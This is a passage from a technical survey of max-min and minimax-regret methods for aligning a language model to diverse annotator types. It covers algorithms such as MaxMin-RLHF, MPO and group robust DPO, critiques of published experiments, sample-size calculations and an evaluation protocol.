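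### Updating the policy for the currently worst type

The policy stage of MaxMin-RLHF does not use the mixture weights. In each round, Chakraborty and colleagues compute every type's expected reward under the current policy, pick the type with the lowest, and make a PPO update to increase that type's reward, with the usual KL penalty. The penalty is the same for all types, so it does not affect which type the algorithm picks. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns the last policy. The paper gives no convergence result.

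Large updates make this procedure oscillate. In the example, suppose each round trains the policy to its optimum for the chosen type. Training for the B type lowers the probability of A to 0.27, which leaves the A type worst off with a reward of 0.54. Training for the A type then raises the probability to 0.88, which leaves the B type worst off with a reward of 0.12. The policy keeps alternating between these two points, so the lowest reward is below 0.67 whenever training stops.

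With small updates, the policy instead hovers around $p = 1/3$. The algorithm then makes about 10% of its updates on the A type and 90% on the B type, because the updates cancel out only in those proportions. These proportions match the least favorable weights. If the policy can be any distribution, the algorithm is a standard subgradient method, which converges if the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

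Sampling noise causes a subtler error. The algorithm estimates expected rewards from a limited number of responses, and near the solution the types' rewards are almost equal, so it often misidentifies which type is worst off. If each check in the example samples 64 responses and the updates are small, the policy settles at a probability of about 0.39 for A. The B type gets 0.61 instead of 0.67 because the algorithm selects the A type too often by chance. Larger samples or a running average of each type's reward would fix this. Checking on a small batch of prompts also moves the objective toward the per-prompt version, since the algorithm then protects whichever type is worst off on that batch.

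### Multiplicative weights

A steadier method keeps all $K$ weights and changes them gradually. After each policy update, it sets

$$\lambda_k \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\lambda_k \exp\big(-s\,V_k(\pi)\big)}{\sum_l \lambda_l \exp\big(-s\,V_l(\pi)\big)},$$

where $s$ is a step size. A type that gets less than the others gains weight, and the next PPO update uses the reward $\sum_k \lambda_k r_k$. Because the updates multiply, the weights depend on the whole history of rewards and not just on who was worst off in the last round.

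The standard analysis assumes that each round trains the policy to its optimum for the current weights. If the expected rewards stay within a range of width $R$ and the step size suits the number of rounds, the objective falls short of its best value by at most

$$\varepsilon = R\sqrt{\frac{\log K}{2T}}.$$

With four types, a range of 5 and 1,000 rounds, this is 0.13. The guarantee covers a policy that picks one of the $T$ saved policies at random for each response, which is impractical for a large language model.

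Averaging the weights instead works better. The averaged weights $\bar\lambda$ come within the same $\varepsilon$ of minimizing $G$, and the closed form implies that, for any weights,

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\lambda^*}\,\|\,\pi_\lambda\big) \;\le\; G(\lambda) - G(\lambda^*).$$

A developer can therefore run the game, average the weights, and train one final policy on the averaged reward. The final policy is within $\varepsilon/\beta$ nats of the max-min policy. This bound is weak at $\beta = 0.1$, where it equals $10\varepsilon$ nats, in line with the sensitivity described above. In practice PPO makes only a few updates between weight changes, so the analysis is only a guide to what should work.

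### Minimizing the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues start from the $K$ policies that EM-DPO produces and look for one policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Their objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_w \sum_k w_k\Big(\big[R_k(\pi)\big]^+ + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big),$$

where the weights $w_k$ again sum to one and $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ replaces negative regrets with zero. A regret can be negative because each type's own policy maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, and another policy may earn more reward at the cost of a larger penalty. In the two-response example, minimax regret gives A with probability 0.68. Both types then fall 0.41 short of their own policies, and the B type gets 0.32. The paper has three algorithms for this objective.

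**The direct version** first generates responses from each type's policy to estimate the reward it measures regret against. At each training step, it generates responses from the current policy, scores them under all $K$ type policies, and updates the policy by gradient descent and $w$ by multiplicative weights. This follows the objective closely, apart from sampling error, but it takes a lot of compute, and the paper states no guarantee for it.

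**The lightweight version** avoids generating text at every step. In each round, it gives annotator $i$ the weight $\sum_k w_k\gamma_{ik}$, runs a few batches of DPO on the existing comparisons with those weights, estimates the regrets, and updates $w$. With Mistral 7B on eight H100 GPUs, the initial generation and scoring took about an hour, and each of the 20 rounds took about 15 minutes. The paper gives no guarantee for this version either, and the approximation is cruder than it looks.

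- Type $k$'s comparisons enter the loss with a total weight proportional to $\eta_k w_k$ when annotators have equal numbers of comparisons. The types' shares, which drop out of the exact game, therefore come back in.
- Weighted DPO averages the types' choices, while the exact solution averages their rewards. With two responses, the right weights can still produce the right policy. With more, DPO ranks responses by a weighted Borda count, and there may be no weights that give the minimax policy.
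- The printed update sets $w_k$ in proportion to $\exp(sR_k)$, using only the latest regret, with $s = 0.01$. If one of four types has a regret of 3.5 and the others have none, its weight rises from 25% to just 25.7%. Even if the code accumulates regrets over all 20 rounds, as multiplicative weights should, the weight reaches only 40%. A type with 5% of the comparisons would then count as if it had about 10%.

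At these settings, the weights can help a small type only slightly. Using a larger step size and dividing each type's weight by its share would bring the method closer to its stated objective.

**The mixture version** involves no training and considers only policies of the form $\sum_k w_k\pi_k$, which pick one type's policy at random for each response. The regrets then depend on a $K \times K$ table of how well each type's policy serves each type, so the problem becomes a small matrix game. A variant of multiplicative weights solves this game with an error that shrinks as $\log K\,\log T/T$. This is the strongest guarantee of the three, but it covers a narrower problem that omits the KL penalty and compares the result only with other mixtures.

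Restricting the policy to mixtures of the types' own policies matters when a compromise exists. Suppose a uniform reference policy, $\beta = 0.5$ and three responses, worth 3, 2 and 0 to one type and 0, 2 and 3 to the other. Both types like the middle response, but each type's own policy gives it only 12% of the time, so any mixture of the two does too. The even mixture gives each type an expected reward of 1.56. Taking the geometric mean of the two policies' probabilities and renormalizing would give the middle response 58% of the time and raise each type's expected reward to 1.79.

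### Combining trained policies by multiplication

MPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses that multiplication. Writing each type's reward in terms of its own policy, as DPO does, turns the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ into

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

A developer who already has the $K$ policies needs only the weights. Wang and colleagues assume that the policies come from labeled preferences and leave unobserved types to future work, but the policies from EM-DPO would also work. All $K$ policies must share the same reference policy and $\beta$.

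To find the weights, the algorithm repeatedly draws a prompt, generates $m$ responses from the reference policy ($m = 40$ in the experiments), estimates the slope of $\mathbb{E}_x\log Z_\lambda(x)$ from the policies' probabilities, and updates the weights multiplicatively. It returns the average of the weights over all steps.

Because MPO takes its rewards from policies, it minimizes the largest alignment gap. In the two-response example, it gives A with probability 0.60 and leaves the B type with 0.40, compared with 0.67 under max-min on the original rewards. MPO therefore uses less compute than MaxMin-RLHF but can produce a different policy, although Wang and colleagues present it as an alternative.

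They prove that the error in $\mathbb{E}_x\log Z_\lambda(x)$ is at most

$$\epsilon_m = O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\Big) + O\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance across reference responses of the quantity inside the logarithm. The second part arises because the logarithm of a sample average is biased. Their bound on the distance between the resulting policy and the optimal one grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon_m}$ and needs a further condition on the shape of the function. The inequality from the previous subsection on multiplicative weights gives a better result without that condition: the KL divergence is at most $\epsilon_m$ itself. To bring it below $\delta$, $m$ has to grow only as $1/\delta$, not as $1/\delta^2$.

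The main difficulty is that an estimate of $Z_\lambda$ from reference responses has high variance when the combined policy prefers responses that the reference policy rarely gives. As a rule of thumb, a reliable estimate needs about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples, where KL is the divergence between the combined policy and the reference. That is about 20 responses at 3 nats and 22,000 at 10 nats. Forty responses per prompt may be enough at a large $\beta$, but probably not at a small one.

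Wang and colleagues found that the learned weights differed more at $\beta = 0.1$ than at $\beta = 0.5$, and suggested that a strong penalty keeps all the policies close to the reference. Slow learning could also contribute, because similar policies give similar slopes, which leave the weights near their equal starting values after a fixed number of steps. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on humor, one of three objectives, ended near zero. The theory predicts this for an objective that is not the worst off, and the policy trained for harmlessness already scored well on humor.

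The printed algorithm omits a division by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that the objective includes, so it counts the reference probabilities twice and shifts the weights toward whatever suits common responses. The formula multiplies the probabilities of whole responses, but a practical decoder has to multiply next-token probabilities and rescale them at every token. This gives a somewhat different distribution because it doesn't account for how much the policies will disagree later in the response.

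### Protecting the group with the highest loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, play the game directly on preference data. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for an unrelated algorithm, group relative policy optimization.) They minimize the largest DPO loss of any group:

$$\min_\pi \max_\lambda \sum_g \lambda_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g).$$

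Each step draws a group with probability $N_g/N$, where $N_g$ is the group's number of comparisons and $N$ is the total, then draws one comparison from that group and computes its loss $\ell$. The algorithm multiplies $\lambda_g$ by $\exp(sN\ell/N_g)$, rescales the weights, and takes a gradient step on the policy scaled by $N\lambda_g/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ offsets how often each group is drawn, but it makes training noisy for small groups. A group with 2% of the data is drawn in one step out of 50 on average, and its gradient is then multiplied by 50. The paper defines the loss without its minus sign, so copying it literally would reverse both updates.

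The average of the policy's parameters over training is guaranteed to have an error of order $1/\sqrt T$. Averaging parameters produces a single usable model, unlike averaging policies. But the proof requires a convex loss, which in practice means training only the final layer. When all of a language model's layers are trained, the result suggests a similar error but doesn't guarantee it.

The method assumes known groups and writes the group's name or description into the prompt. A flexible enough policy could then give every group its own best responses, so the groups would not conflict. The group weights matter because the groups share the policy's parameters and some are harder to fit. The method therefore trains a personalized model evenly across groups, and users must reveal their group to benefit.

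Replacing group labels with the fitted types' responsibilities fails, as the two-response example shows. The A type picks A 88% of the time and the B type picks it 27% of the time. If the policy's implied probability of preferring A is $q$, the two types' losses are equal only at $q = 0.5$, which is also where the larger loss is smallest. DPO then learns no reward difference, and the policy stays at the reference. The same happens for any two types on opposite sides of 50%, however strong their preferences are.

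Noise also affects loss differently from reward. Annotators who choose at random have an average loss of at least 0.69 whatever the policy does, so weight builds up on their group even though training cannot help it. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative, and offer a version that balances worst-group loss against average loss.

### Max-min while the model is answering

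*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies max-min without retraining the language model. Controlled decoding steers a model as it writes, using scorers that estimate the reward a partial response will eventually receive. The paper sets up a game between the sampling policy and the weights on several objectives, such as helpfulness and safety. It reduces the game to a convex problem for the weights and derives the best sampling policy in closed form. The derivation above has the same structure, and the fitted types' rewards could replace the paper's objectives.

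A decoder handles one prompt at a time, so it identifies the worst-off type for each prompt rather than on average. The developer can add a type or change $\beta$ without retraining the language model. Because the problem is convex, the decoder can find the right weights for the scores it has, but those scores are predictions about unfinished text, and their errors carry over to the weights. Son and colleagues report that the method needs little more computation than ordinary controlled decoding, and they also distill it into a model that no longer needs the decoder.

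### Memory

The methods differ most in how many models they keep loaded, both during training and afterwards.

| Method | During training | When answering users |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Policy, reference, PPO's value model, $K$ reward models | One policy |
| Multiplicative weights with PPO | The same, plus $K$ weights | One policy |
| Minimax regret, direct | Policy, reference, $K$ type policies | One policy |
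| Minimax regret, lightweight | Policy and reference, with the $K$ type policies loaded for scoring | One policy |
| Minimax regret, mixture | Reference and type policies, for scoring only | $K$ policies, one per response |
| MPO | Reference and $K$ type policies, for scoring only | $K$ policies, all running at every token |
| Group robust optimization | Policy and reference | One policy and the user's group |
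| Max-min decoding | Scorers for the $K$ types | Language model and scorers, or one distilled policy |

If the type policies or reward models are adapters on a shared base, storing $K$ of them takes little more memory than storing one, but scoring a response still takes $K$ passes through the network. For a developer with fitted reward models who wants to serve one policy, multiplicative weights with PPO seems the best choice. It adds almost no computation to MaxMin-RLHF, it is less prone to oscillation, and its weights show which types are limiting the result. When the policy stays close to the reference, the developer can also estimate $\lambda^*$ before training by scoring reference responses with the reward models and minimizing $G$, then train the policy once.

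## Measuring what each type receives

A policy trained by max-min can still serve a type badly if that type's fitted reward is wrong or if training stopped too early. A developer has to test the finished policy on each type separately to find out. Researchers use several measures for this, which can give conflicting results for the same policy.

### Four measures

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
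|---|---|---|
| Win rate by type | How often type $k$ prefers the policy's response to another model's | Strength of preference, or a weak comparison model |
| Expected reward by type | $V_k(\pi)$ | Errors in the reward model |
| Regret from the type's own policy | $V_k(\pi_k) - V_k(\pi)$ | A poor $\pi_k$ |
| Cost to the majority | The majority's $V$ under the expected-utility policy, minus its $V$ under max-min | What the minority gained in return |

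The main advantage of a win rate is that it needs no reward model. But it doesn't measure how strongly a type prefers one response to another. If a type slightly prefers the new response on 60% of prompts and finds it offensive on the other 40%, the win rate is still 60%. The win rate also depends on how the evaluator counts ties. A policy with 10 wins, 5 losses and 85 ties has a win rate of 67% if the evaluator drops the ties and 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win.

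Expected reward does reflect strength of preference, but it depends on which reward model is used. The policy may have learned to exploit errors in the model it trained against, so a second model fitted to held-out comparisons gives a fairer score. Wang and colleagues report each reward as the number of standard deviations above the reference policy's mean. This puts all the types on one chart, but it assumes that a standard deviation matters equally to each of them.

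The majority's loss is informative only when reported with the minority's gain. In the earlier example with two responses and a 90% majority, each majority member loses 1.02 and each minority member gains 0.52 when the policy changes from expected-utility to max-min. Both policies should use the same fitted types, because a comparison with the single-reward baseline would mix the effect of the welfare rule with the effect of fitting several reward models.

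Wang and colleagues tested MPO, their method for combining policies, with and without the helpfulness policy. Including it raised the helpfulness reward from −0.11 to 0.05 standard deviations but lowered the harmlessness and humor rewards by 0.10 each.

With several types, researchers usually also report the lowest score among them. *APPA* (2026), which trains one policy for several groups, averages each group's score over all questions and then takes the lowest average. Averaging first can hide prompts on which a type does badly, as in the earlier example where two types swap places on half of the prompts.

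The minimum of several noisy scores is also biased downward. Suppose four types all have a true win rate of 55%, and each estimate has a standard error of 7 points. The lowest estimate will average about 48%, so a policy that serves all four types equally will appear to serve one of them worse. The evaluator can avoid this by finding the worst-off type on one set of prompts and measuring its score on another.

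### MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues published two tests of their max-min policy on language models that were small for the time. The first used GPT-2 and the film reviews described earlier, where a 20% minority preferred brevity. The single-reward policy wrote very positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy wrote positive, short ones.

This is a good result for the minority, but an easy one, because a short, positive review satisfies both types. The scores were average sentiment and average length, which show whether the policy moved in the right direction but not whether a reader would like the reviews. Chakraborty and colleagues report clustering results only for their second experiment, so this experiment doesn't show that their algorithm can find a 20% minority without labels.

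In the second test, GPT-4 simulated the annotators, using a one-sentence instruction for each group. The three pairs of groups, introduced earlier, preferred school-level or PhD-level answers, concise or informative ones, and friendly or unfriendly ones. The policies started from Tulu2-7B, an open model from 2023. GPT-4 then judged whether the trained policy or the original Tulu2-7B had answered better according to each group's instruction. The test used 50 prompts. The table gives win rates in percent. The ratios show the mix of the two groups in the data for the single-reward models, with the first group of each pair in the majority.

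| Policy | School-level | PhD-level | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

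Chakraborty and colleagues emphasize the comparison with single-reward models trained on unbalanced data. The minority's win rate is 14.9, 10.0 and 10.6 points higher with max-min than with the 10:1 model in the three pairs. But they fitted the user types for the max-min policy on an even split of users, so the two policies differ in data as well as method.

The fair comparison for max-min is with the single-reward model trained at 1:1. Max-min scores higher than that model for both groups in every pair, by 1.5 and 8.0 points in the first pair, 0.8 and 2.0 in the second, and 1.9 and 2.9 in the third. The second group in each pair gains 4.3 points on average over the 1:1 model, compared with 11.8 over the 10:1 model, so almost two-thirds of the apparent benefit to the minority comes from having balanced data.

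A developer who can't see annotators' types can't balance them, so the 10:1 model is the realistic alternative. But that developer would also have to fit the types from 10:1 data, and this experiment did not include a policy trained that way.

### How much 50 prompts can show

With 50 independent verdicts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} = 7.1 \text{ points}.$$

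The highest win rate in the table, 60%, is only 1.4 standard errors above an even split. The standard error of the difference between two policies' win rates is about 10 points if their verdicts are independent, and perhaps 7 if using the same prompts makes them correlated. Even the 8-point gain for the PhD-level group could easily be due to chance.

The real errors may be somewhat smaller, because GPT-4 probably judged some prompts more than once. The exact figure for the concise group at 1:1 is 53.73%, which 50 or fewer single verdicts cannot produce, even if ties count as half. Repeated verdicts reduce the noise in GPT-4's judgments but not the error from using only 50 prompts.

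All six gains over the 1:1 baseline are positive, but both groups in a pair judge the same two policies, so the table has closer to three independent results than six. Three independent results would all be positive by chance one time in eight, compared with one time in 64 for six. The evidence against the 10:1 model is a little stronger, because the average minority gain of 11.8 points is about twice its standard error if we treat the three pairs as independent.

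A developer can calculate in advance how many prompts a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent verdicts must be

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780.$$

Detecting a win rate 10 points away from 50% takes about 190 verdicts, and detecting one 3 points away takes about 2,200. With 50 verdicts, the chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% is only 11%, and the true rate would have to be about 69% for that chance to reach 80%.

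These figures are for comparing one policy with one alternative. Showing that two policies' win rates against a third model differ by 5 points takes about 1,560 verdicts for each policy. Having annotators compare the two policies' responses directly usually takes fewer verdicts.

An imperfect judge raises the numbers further. Suppose GPT-4 gives the same verdict as a real member of the type 75% of the time and errs equally in both directions. A true win rate of 60% would then appear as

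$$0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.40 = 55\%,$$

and the test would need about 780 verdicts instead of 190. If the judge imitates a minority less accurately than the majority, the minority's win rate will look closer to 50% than it is, whether the policy serves it well or badly.

### Pleasing friends and enemies of friendliness

The max-min policy beat Tulu2-7B for both the friendly-answer group (57.8%) and the unfriendly-answer group (55.6%). These win rates add up to 113%, so the same response must have won with both groups on at least about 13% of prompts. If GPT-4 had judged tone alone, each response that won with one group would have lost with the other, and the win rates would have added up to 100%.

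The policy's responses must therefore have gained something that GPT-4 rewarded under both groups' instructions, such as accuracy, detail or length. Averaging the two win rates in each pair roughly measures this shared improvement, because a pure difference in taste cancels out.

| Policy | School-level and PhD-level | Concise and informative | Friendly and unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 58.8 | 55.3 | 56.7 |
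| Single reward, 1:1 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.5 |

At 10:1, the minority lost as much as the majority gained over Tulu2-7B. Under max-min, both groups gained. This partly supports the method, because a policy that has to raise the lower of two opposed rewards can do so only through qualities that both types like. However, GPT-4 supplied both the training preferences and the test verdicts, so a policy that had only picked up more of GPT-4's general habits would also win with both groups. Comparing the length and accuracy of responses across policies would help separate these explanations.

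The win rates suggest that the unfriendly group received better answers but not unfriendly ones. Its win rate was within about two points of the friendly group's, as one would expect if the responses were fairly neutral in tone. Scoring a minority's distinctive taste directly, for example by rating how friendly the responses are, would better show whether that taste had any effect.

The majority group, listed first in each pair, also did 0.5 to 2.4 points better under max-min than under the 10:1 model trained mostly for it. When types conflict, protecting one should hurt the other, as in the two-response example. Either the shared improvement outweighed that loss on these prompts, or the test was too small to show a loss of a few points.

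### What EM-DPO's regrets measure

Chidambaram and colleagues report regret instead of win rates. They trained a single policy with the lightweight version of their minimax-regret method, starting from the four policies that EM-DPO produced, one for each type. They compared it with plain DPO trained on all annotators' choices, and with picking one of the four policies at random for each response.

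| Data and policy | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, minimax regret | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, plain DPO | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 | 3.18 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, random choice | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 | 3.54 |
| MPI, minimax regret | 0 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.74 | 3.44 |
| MPI, plain DPO | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 1.46 | 4.14 |
| MPI, random choice | 5.98 | 6.26 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 6.26 |

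On GlobalOpinionQA, the poll data, the method cut the largest regret by 46% compared with plain DPO. On MPI, the personality data, it cut the largest regret by only 17%, and type 4's regret rose from 1.46 to 1.74. Chidambaram and colleagues say the method almost halved the regrets on MPI, which is right compared with random choice but not compared with plain DPO.

Regret is measured in Bradley–Terry reward, so it can be converted to a choice probability. A gap of 3.44 means that type 2 would choose its own policy's response over the shared policy's 97% of the time, if the gap were the same on every prompt. Under plain DPO, the figure would be 98%. On GlobalOpinionQA, the gap of 1.73 corresponds to 85%, compared with 96% under plain DPO. If the fitted rewards are accurate, the shared policy still serves the worst-off type poorly on both datasets. But the reward margins discussed earlier suggest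 that EM-DPO's policies are overconfident, which would inflate these numbers.

A more basic problem is that these regrets are for the fitted types, measured against the fitted types' own policies. EM does not use country labels, so a fitted type may combine people from several countries, even though Chidambaram and colleagues call the four GlobalOpinionQA types Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. MPI has four fitted types but only three true personalities, so the types can't match one to one.

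In the earlier example, EM merged a 10% type into a 30% type. The merged type has a reward gap of 0.85 in favor of the long response. With $\beta = 1$ and an even reference policy, its own policy gives the long response 70% of the time. If the shared policy does the same, the merged type's regret is zero. But the 10% type has a gap of 2.2 in favor of the short response, and its own policy would give that response 90% of the time. If we count the short response as worth 2.2 and the long one as worth nothing, this type gets 0.66 from the shared policy instead of 1.98 from its own. Its true regret is 1.3, which is missing from the results because EM never fitted the 10% type separately.

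Even a type that EM finds may have a poor policy. In the earlier test on MPI, the best-fitting policies predicted only 58% of the choices of the two opposed personalities, so low regret relative to those policies would be weak evidence that these personalities are well served. Type 4 on GlobalOpinionQA has zero regret even when the policy that answers is picked at random, although three-quarters of the time it is another type's policy. Either the other policies score at least as well on Type 4's fitted reward as its own policy does, or that reward hardly distinguishes between responses.

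Chidambaram and colleagues could have avoided much of this uncertainty, because they had also trained a DPO policy for each known country. If they had measured regret for each country's simulated users relative to that country's policy, they would have found any country that EM had fitted poorly.

### Repeats by other researchers and tests with people

Wang and colleagues ran MaxMin-RLHF on a newer model, Qwen 2.5-7B, as a baseline for MPO. They used ready-made reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor instead of fitted types, so the experiment tests only the policy stage. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare each policy with the reference model, then excluded ties.

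| Policy | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF, $\beta = 0.1$ | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| Equal-weight merge, $\beta = 0.1$ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| MPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, $\beta = 0.5$ | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| Equal-weight merge, $\beta = 0.5$ | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

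At both settings, MaxMin-RLHF lost to the reference model on helpfulness. Its lowest win rate was no better than that of a simple merge, which averages the parameters of three single-objective policies. This is disappointing for a method designed to raise the minimum. The most likely explanation is a mismatch between training and testing. Training raised the lowest score from the reward models, but the judges may have assessed helpfulness differently, so a policy with a high expected reward can still have a low win rate.

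Wang and colleagues repeated the film review experiment with LLaMA 3.2-3B on 400 prompts. Their single-reward policy again favored one type, but this time it failed on positive sentiment instead of brevity. The failure therefore seems to recur, but which type loses depends on the setup.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, reran the GPT-2 setting with known groups. They also trained a second max-min policy on the true rewards, which are available because the annotators are simulated. The difference between the two policies' scores measures the loss from estimating the rewards, separate from the loss from sharing a policy. With a 20% minority, the minority's average score was 0.67 under the policy trained on fitted rewards and 0.81 under the one trained on true rewards. Average score and win rate did not always agree. As the minority's share rose from 10% to 20%, its average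 score under the fitted-reward policy improved from 0.65 to 0.67, but its win rate against the true-reward policy fell from 28% to 24%.

Both groups of researchers were promoting rival methods, and neither used human raters. Few tests, if any, have had real members of each type judge a max-min policy. The nearest example is *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), which converted answers from a values survey into synthetic comparisons and used them to train a separate policy for each country. In a blind evaluation, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting responses more typical of their country's values than those of baseline models.

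Each person saw 10 prompts, with the two responses in random order and both models told to stay under 100 words. These are good precautions, but two other choices would not suit a test of types. Agarwal and colleagues asked which response was more typical of the country, because a small sample of raters could not represent it. In a test of types, raters should instead say which response they personally prefer. The study also used the 36 prompts with the largest differences between the models, as measured by an automated judge. This makes differences easier to see, but it would overstate how much a policy changes responses in ordinary use.

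### An evaluation protocol

The protocol below combines these precautions with the sample-size calculation. It applies once the developer has fitted the types and trained a max-min policy.

1. **Recruit new raters and place them in types first.** Give each rater a separate set of comparisons and compute responsibilities from those. As calculated earlier, placing most members of a 20% minority reliably can take about 30 comparisons each. Never use the test verdicts to assign types, because a rater who liked the policy would then tend to end up in a type that it serves well.

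2. **Keep the raters who fit no type.** Report their results separately, along with results for groups that people identify with, such as age or nationality. A minority that EM missed can show up only here. Simulations in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found 24 to 28 image-and-prompt pairs that South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged as biased and other raters marked as safe. A panel without those raters would have passed them.

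3. **Train the right comparison policies.** These are a single-reward policy and an expected-utility policy, both from the same comparisons as the max-min policy, plus a policy for each type and the reference model. Give all the trained policies similar amounts of training and the same $\beta$.

4. **Use the same prompts for every type.** Participants in the study reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) all saw the same set of responses, so differences between groups could not come from differences in topic. Draw the prompts from real use, and show each one to one rater of every type. Hide which policy wrote which response, randomize the order, limit the length and include attention checks.

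5. **Ask for a preference and its strength.** Let raters declare a tie. Report wins, losses and ties separately, so that readers can compute the win rate either way.

6. **Set the sample size for the smallest type.** Detecting a 5-point departure from 50% takes about 780 decisive verdicts from that type. If a third of verdicts are ties, it takes 1,170 prompts. Verdicts from one person also tend to agree with each other. With 20 decisive verdicts per rater and a correlation of 0.05 between them, 780 becomes about 1,520, or 76 raters. Recruit extra members of small types directly, because a random sample would need about 20 raters for each member of a 5% type.

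7. **Report every type, with error bars.** Give each type's win rate against the single-reward and expected-utility policies and its regret from its own policy, and put the cost to the majority next to the minority's gain. Break the results down by topic, and confirm the worst-off type's score on new prompts.

8. **Repeat the whole pipeline.** Refit the types from different starting points, retrain the policies and test again. More prompts reduce the uncertainty about one trained policy, but they can't show whether the next run of EM would find the same minority.

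A developer who can't afford human raters for every candidate policy can screen candidates with a language-model judge. The developer should first measure the judge's agreement with human raters separately for each type, on a few hundred verdicts, because a judge that is accurate for the majority may be close to chance for the minority.

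## Why a fitted minority can still go unprotected

Max-min training protects a type of annotator only through its fitted reward. If that reward is wrong, or blends the tastes of people who disagree, the policy can increase the reward without helping the minority. Max-min training also gives a cluster of careless or dishonest annotators the same protection as a real minority.

### How reward errors reach the policy

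Write $\hat V_k(\pi)$ for type $k$'s expected reward according to its fitted reward model, and suppose this is within $\varepsilon_k$ of the true $V_k(\pi)$ for every policy. Let $F(\pi) = \min_k V_k(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, let $\hat F$ be the same objective with the fitted rewards, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest $\varepsilon_k$. Changing every type's reward by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the lowest one by at most $\varepsilon$, so $F$ and $\hat F$ never differ by more than that. If $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat F$ and $\pi^*$ maximizes $F$, then

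$$F(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat F(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat F(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; F(\pi^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

The max-min policy therefore loses at most twice the largest error. For the expected-utility policy, the same argument bounds the loss by $2\sum_k \eta_k\varepsilon_k$, so a small type's error counts only in proportion to its share. Under max-min, the type with the least certain reward, usually the smallest type, determines the bound.

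A reward model is fitted less precisely for a type with 20 annotators than for one with 2,000. If everyone answers the same question once and the true reward gap is 1, the fitted gap has a standard error of 0.50 for the small type and 0.05 for the large one. With errors of that size, the bound is 1.0 under max-min but 0.11 under expected utility.

The actual loss can be much smaller. In the earlier two-response example, the B type values response B at 1 and response A at 0, and the correct max-min policy gives each type 0.67. Suppose the B type has 20 members and its fitted gap is one standard error too high, at 1.5 instead of 1. The B type then looks better off than it is, so the policy moves toward A and the B type's true reward falls to 0.57. With 2,000 members, overestimating the gap by one standard error would lower the reward only to 0.66.

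The condition that the error is small for every policy is hard to meet. If 20 annotators each make 20 comparisons, the 400 comparisons leave at least 368 directions undetermined in a linear reward on the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2. A policy trained with a weak KL penalty can move along those directions, and Halpern and colleagues warn that optimization can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model.

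### SharedRep-RLHF and shrinking minorities

Mukherjee and colleagues reran the film review experiment to measure what happens as the minority shrinks. Their majority wanted short reviews, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. They ran a similar test on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In that test, the majority's score was 80% brevity and 20% correctness, and the minority's was 80% step-by-step Socratic explanation and 20% correctness. Group membership was known in both experiments.

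The table gives the minority's average true score under MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model to each group, and under their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF.

| Minority share | Films: separate | Films: shared | Math: separate | Math: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
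| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A max-min policy trained on the annotators' true rewards scored 0.808 on films and 0.415 on math.

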